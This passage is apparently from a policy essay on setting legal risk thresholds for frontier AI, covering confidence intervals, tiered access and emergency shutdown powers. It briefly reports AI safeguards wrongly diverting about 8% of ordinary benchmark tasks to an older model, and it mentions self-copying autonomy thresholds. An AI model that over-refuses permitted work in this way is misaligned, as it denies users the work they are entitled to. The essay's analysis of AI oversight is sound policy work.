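The formula doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the law should stop it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) recommends setting limits where a model would increase a risk substantially, before the increase becomes severe. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the limit when it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. For autonomy, the paper recommends a limit several levels before a model can copy itself.

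They suggest a stricter limit for open-weight models, about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also think some limits should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, which they consider too unreliable.

Raman and colleagues suggest that developers may need to check that the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the average result, is below the limit. This has the same effect as subtracting the measurement error in the formula. If the interval includes the limit, they recommend testing with a larger sample. This rule gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, because a safe model is more likely to pass if its interval is narrower.

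Raman and colleagues say a developer should not justify publishing a model's weights merely by showing that it is little more dangerous than the last open model. If each release could be 10% more dangerous than the one before, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point. But they also say a regulator shouldn't treat every detectable increase in risk as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason to test less carefully. Small increases should instead lead to further investigation.

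They also suggest drawing a firm line earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences usually take longer to build than software fixes, which makes the response time in the formula longer.

Raman and colleagues define "substantial" only as more than detectable, which leaves a regulator a great deal of discretion. Their halfway limit is also imprecise because it depends on the choice of test. Their paper reports that models already matched doctoral-level experts in some biology and chemistry knowledge but did worse when tests included practical feasibility. A halfway limit on a written exam might have blocked new open models when the paper appeared, while the same limit on laboratory work might still allow them. Raman and colleagues accept such flaws and ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Imperfect thresholds are sensible if the alternative is having none,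 but they make later corrections more important.

### False alarms and missed dangers

The trigger of 180 in the example has a serious weakness because it depends on the experts' best estimate of where the danger begins, and the danger may well begin earlier. Suppose it is equally likely to begin anywhere from 180 to 200. The government responds in time only if the danger begins at least 10 points above the trigger, which allows 7 points for progress and 3 for error. If the danger begins higher than that, the rule holds back some progress that would have been safe.

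| Trigger | Chance that the response is too late | Average safe progress held back |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0% | 10 points, or 8.6 months |
| 175 | 25% | 5.6 points, or 4.8 months |
| 180 | 50% | 2.5 points, or 2.1 months |
| 185 | 75% | 0.6 points, or about 2 weeks |

The trigger based on the best estimate is too late half the time. Each point it is lowered reduces the chance of being late by 5 percentage points but adds more delay than the point before. Lowering it by one point from 180 delays safe progress by about 13 days on average, which is worthwhile if a late response would do more harm than about 8.6 months of delay (13 days divided by 0.05). Near 170, lowering it by one point adds about 26 days of delay, so going that low is worthwhile only if a late response would do more harm than about 17 months of delay.

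Experts can help fill in such a table, but they cannot determine how many months of medical research are worth giving up to avoid a given chance of an attack. Freese (2026) writes in a blog post, *The Threshold Problem*, that "deciding what risk other people must live with is political," and adds that the person doing the calculation may have billions invested in continuing. Raman and colleagues note that a rich country may be able to withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic elsewhere. They also cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

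AI safeguards already raise false alarms routinely. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 through its general index of ten tests, the safeguards sent roughly 8% of the tasks to an older model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The tasks were meant to measure ability, so nearly all of these handoffs were presumably false alarms. A false alarm that stops a release affects every user at once, not just one user who gets a slightly worse answer from an older model.

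### Several early triggers

A legislature can reduce the harm from false alarms by attaching mild duties to low triggers and severe ones to high triggers. On the invented scale, a developer might have to report its plans and test results at 166, admit outside testers at 173 and hold back its next step at 180. If scores rise 14 points a year, each trigger gives about six months' notice of the next. The best score is now 174, so outside testers would already be at work. If they found nothing alarming, the developer would have lost some staff time without having to give up a product.

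This arrangement needs more officials and produces more paperwork than a single trigger. If many early alarms are not followed by any danger, officials may also take later ones less seriously. Models can also improve by several points at once. The November record of 174 was 5 points above the previous one, so a single release could cover most of the distance between two triggers. If the pace of progress doubled, the notice would shrink to three months.

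### Who has to prove what

Tests often leave a regulator unsure whether a model is dangerous, so the law also needs a default. The law can block a release until the developer shows that the model is safe, or allow the release until a regulator shows that the model is dangerous.

Raman and colleagues want developers to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Developers know their models best, and a regulator who has to find the danger alone may miss it for lack of access. But a safety case is expensive to prepare, which favours large companies, and nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm. A cautious official could therefore hold back a model indefinitely. Raman and colleagues admit that safety cases may be hard to write for general-purpose models, and that governments will need capable staff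 to judge them.

Allowing release by default protects small developers and makes officials justify their interference. But if the regulator is understaffed or slow, dangerous models will be released, as could happen under the federal framework that OpenAI proposed.

The default can differ between steps. Releasing by default is easier to defend when the model is hosted, and withholding by default is easier to defend when the weights would be published, because waiting is most valuable there. A company could offer hosted access while it prepared the safety case for publication, so the delay would mainly affect people who need to run the model on their own premises.

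### Tiered access

Access to a model can also vary by user. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers.

| Tier | Who gets access | Publication of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Anyone, including anonymous users | Appropriate |
| Exploration, for research and development | Users who meet identity and monitoring requirements that tighten as capability rises | Depends on capability |
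| Frontier | Vetted organisations, with a record of all use | Not allowed |

An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would determine the system's tier. A coding assistant with middling abilities that works for days with authority to change outside systems would go into the frontier tier because of its autonomy. A developer could not avoid this by advertising the assistant as educational, since a declared purpose could raise a system's tier but never lower it.

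Under the proposal's cautious default, a developer that has not yet shown its system to be safe gets the narrowest access its tier allows or is temporarily placed in the next tier up. For open-weight models, the most important evidence is whether the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. The proposal also sets a capability ceiling above all three tiers, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system.

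Using the highest of four ratings makes dangerous systems less likely to be missed, but it also produces more false alarms. If each rating independently has a 10% chance of being too high for a harmless system, about 34% of harmless systems end up in too high a tier. Autonomy is especially hard to rate because it depends partly on the software users connect to a model. Someone could download a mid-tier model and turn it into an autonomous agent the same day. Toh and Jain recognise that tests of an original model are weak evidence about altered versions, so the body assigning tiers would have to judge what a model could become. The paper also doesn't specify the scores that separate tiers, and its ceiling is as hard to locate as any other danger level.

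Anthropic already runs a simple version of tiered access with Fable and Mythos, and vets applicants for Mythos through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The main difference from Toh and Jain's proposal is that Anthropic, rather than public bodies, decides who qualifies.

Toh and Jain concede that their system would concentrate the most capable AI in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers in some countries will publish anyway. In an open letter summarised in the news digest *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, technology companies object more broadly, arguing that open models are more secure because many people can look for flaws, and that closed models create concentrated points of failure. Toh and Jain require access for outside researchers in the upper two tiers, which would preserve some of that scrutiny. It does not help with concentrated points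 of failure, which affected customers in June when they lost Fable 5.

### Review dates and expiry

Any fixed trigger becomes outdated. If a legislature chose 180 when models were gaining 14 points a year and the pace then doubled, the trigger would be 7 points too high until somebody changed it. A yearly review could leave the mistake in place for most of a year. The law could instead require a review whenever the best score had risen by 5 points, which would happen about every four months at the old pace and every two months at the new pace. The law could also contain the formula and let an agency update the numbers. Either approach would create uncertainty for developers, who might plan a model under one trigger and finish it under another.

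A sunset clause in a law guards against a permanent bureaucracy. An order holding back a particular model also needs a time limit, or officials could block the model by never deciding. But what happens when an official misses the deadline should depend on whether the release can be undone. If an order against a hosted release lapses, the government can issue a new one, but if an order against publishing weights lapses, the developer can publish them the same afternoon and no later order can recover the copies. For weights, the law could send a late decision to a court or a more senior official and keep the order in force until one of them rules.

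### Emergency powers

A regulator will sometimes discover a danger after a model has passed every trigger. Governments then tend to use whatever powers they have, as the United States did when it applied export controls to Fable 5. According to Buteau's summary, the analyst Ben Thompson concluded that a business takes a serious risk by building its product on a model the government can shut down without warning.

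A law could make such orders more predictable by naming the official who may issue them, stating the evidence required, limiting each order to perhaps 14 days and giving the company a quick appeal. California's proposed shutdown powers could include such terms. Companies and officials could also rehearse the procedure. A rehearsal before June would probably have shown that Anthropic had difficulty checking customers' nationality, and the company could then have prepared a narrower shutdown.

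Preparation also makes the ordinary rules less restrictive. If a tested procedure cut the response time from six months to one, the trigger in the example could rise from 180 to about 186. This works only when an emergency order can solve the problem, so it would not justify a higher trigger for publishing weights. The drawback is that a government could misuse this standing power, for example against a company that had criticised it. Short orders and outside review reduce that danger, but a company might still lose many customers during a two-week order.

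### Whether a wide margin amounts to a ban

Developers can object that a regulator who allows for every uncertainty will end up forbidding everything. In the example, a regulator who used the lowest plausible danger level, 180, and assumed the doubled pace would set the trigger at 180 − 14 − 3 = 163. The leading American models have already passed that score, so a rule that stopped all work above it would in effect ban frontier development.

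How much the rule forbids also depends on what it requires at the trigger. If companies had to admit outside testers at 163, they could keep working. If the rule only barred publishing weights, it would have had little effect in the summer of 2026, because Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish in July, scored 157. But if open models gained 14 points a year, they would reach 163 around the end of 2026, and the rule would then start to block releases.

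Supporters of wide margins reply that the margins can shrink as tests improve. Suppose research narrows the plausible danger level from between 180 and 200 to between 188 and 192, and better tests cut the measurement error from 3 points to 1. At the old pace, the cautious trigger rises from 170 to 180, which gives developers almost nine more months of progress. Eight of those ten points come from the narrower danger range. Companies that want more freedom would therefore gain more from funding studies of how people could misuse models than from making benchmarks more precise.

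This reply is fair, but it assumes that knowledge improves faster than models do, which recent testing does not support. Research could also show that the danger begins lower than expected, so margins might widen for years. Legislators can at least require the regulator to state publicly, when it sets each trigger, what evidence would justify raising it or lifting a hold. If the regulator cannot name any such evidence, the rule is a ban in practice, and legislators should debate and vote on it as one.
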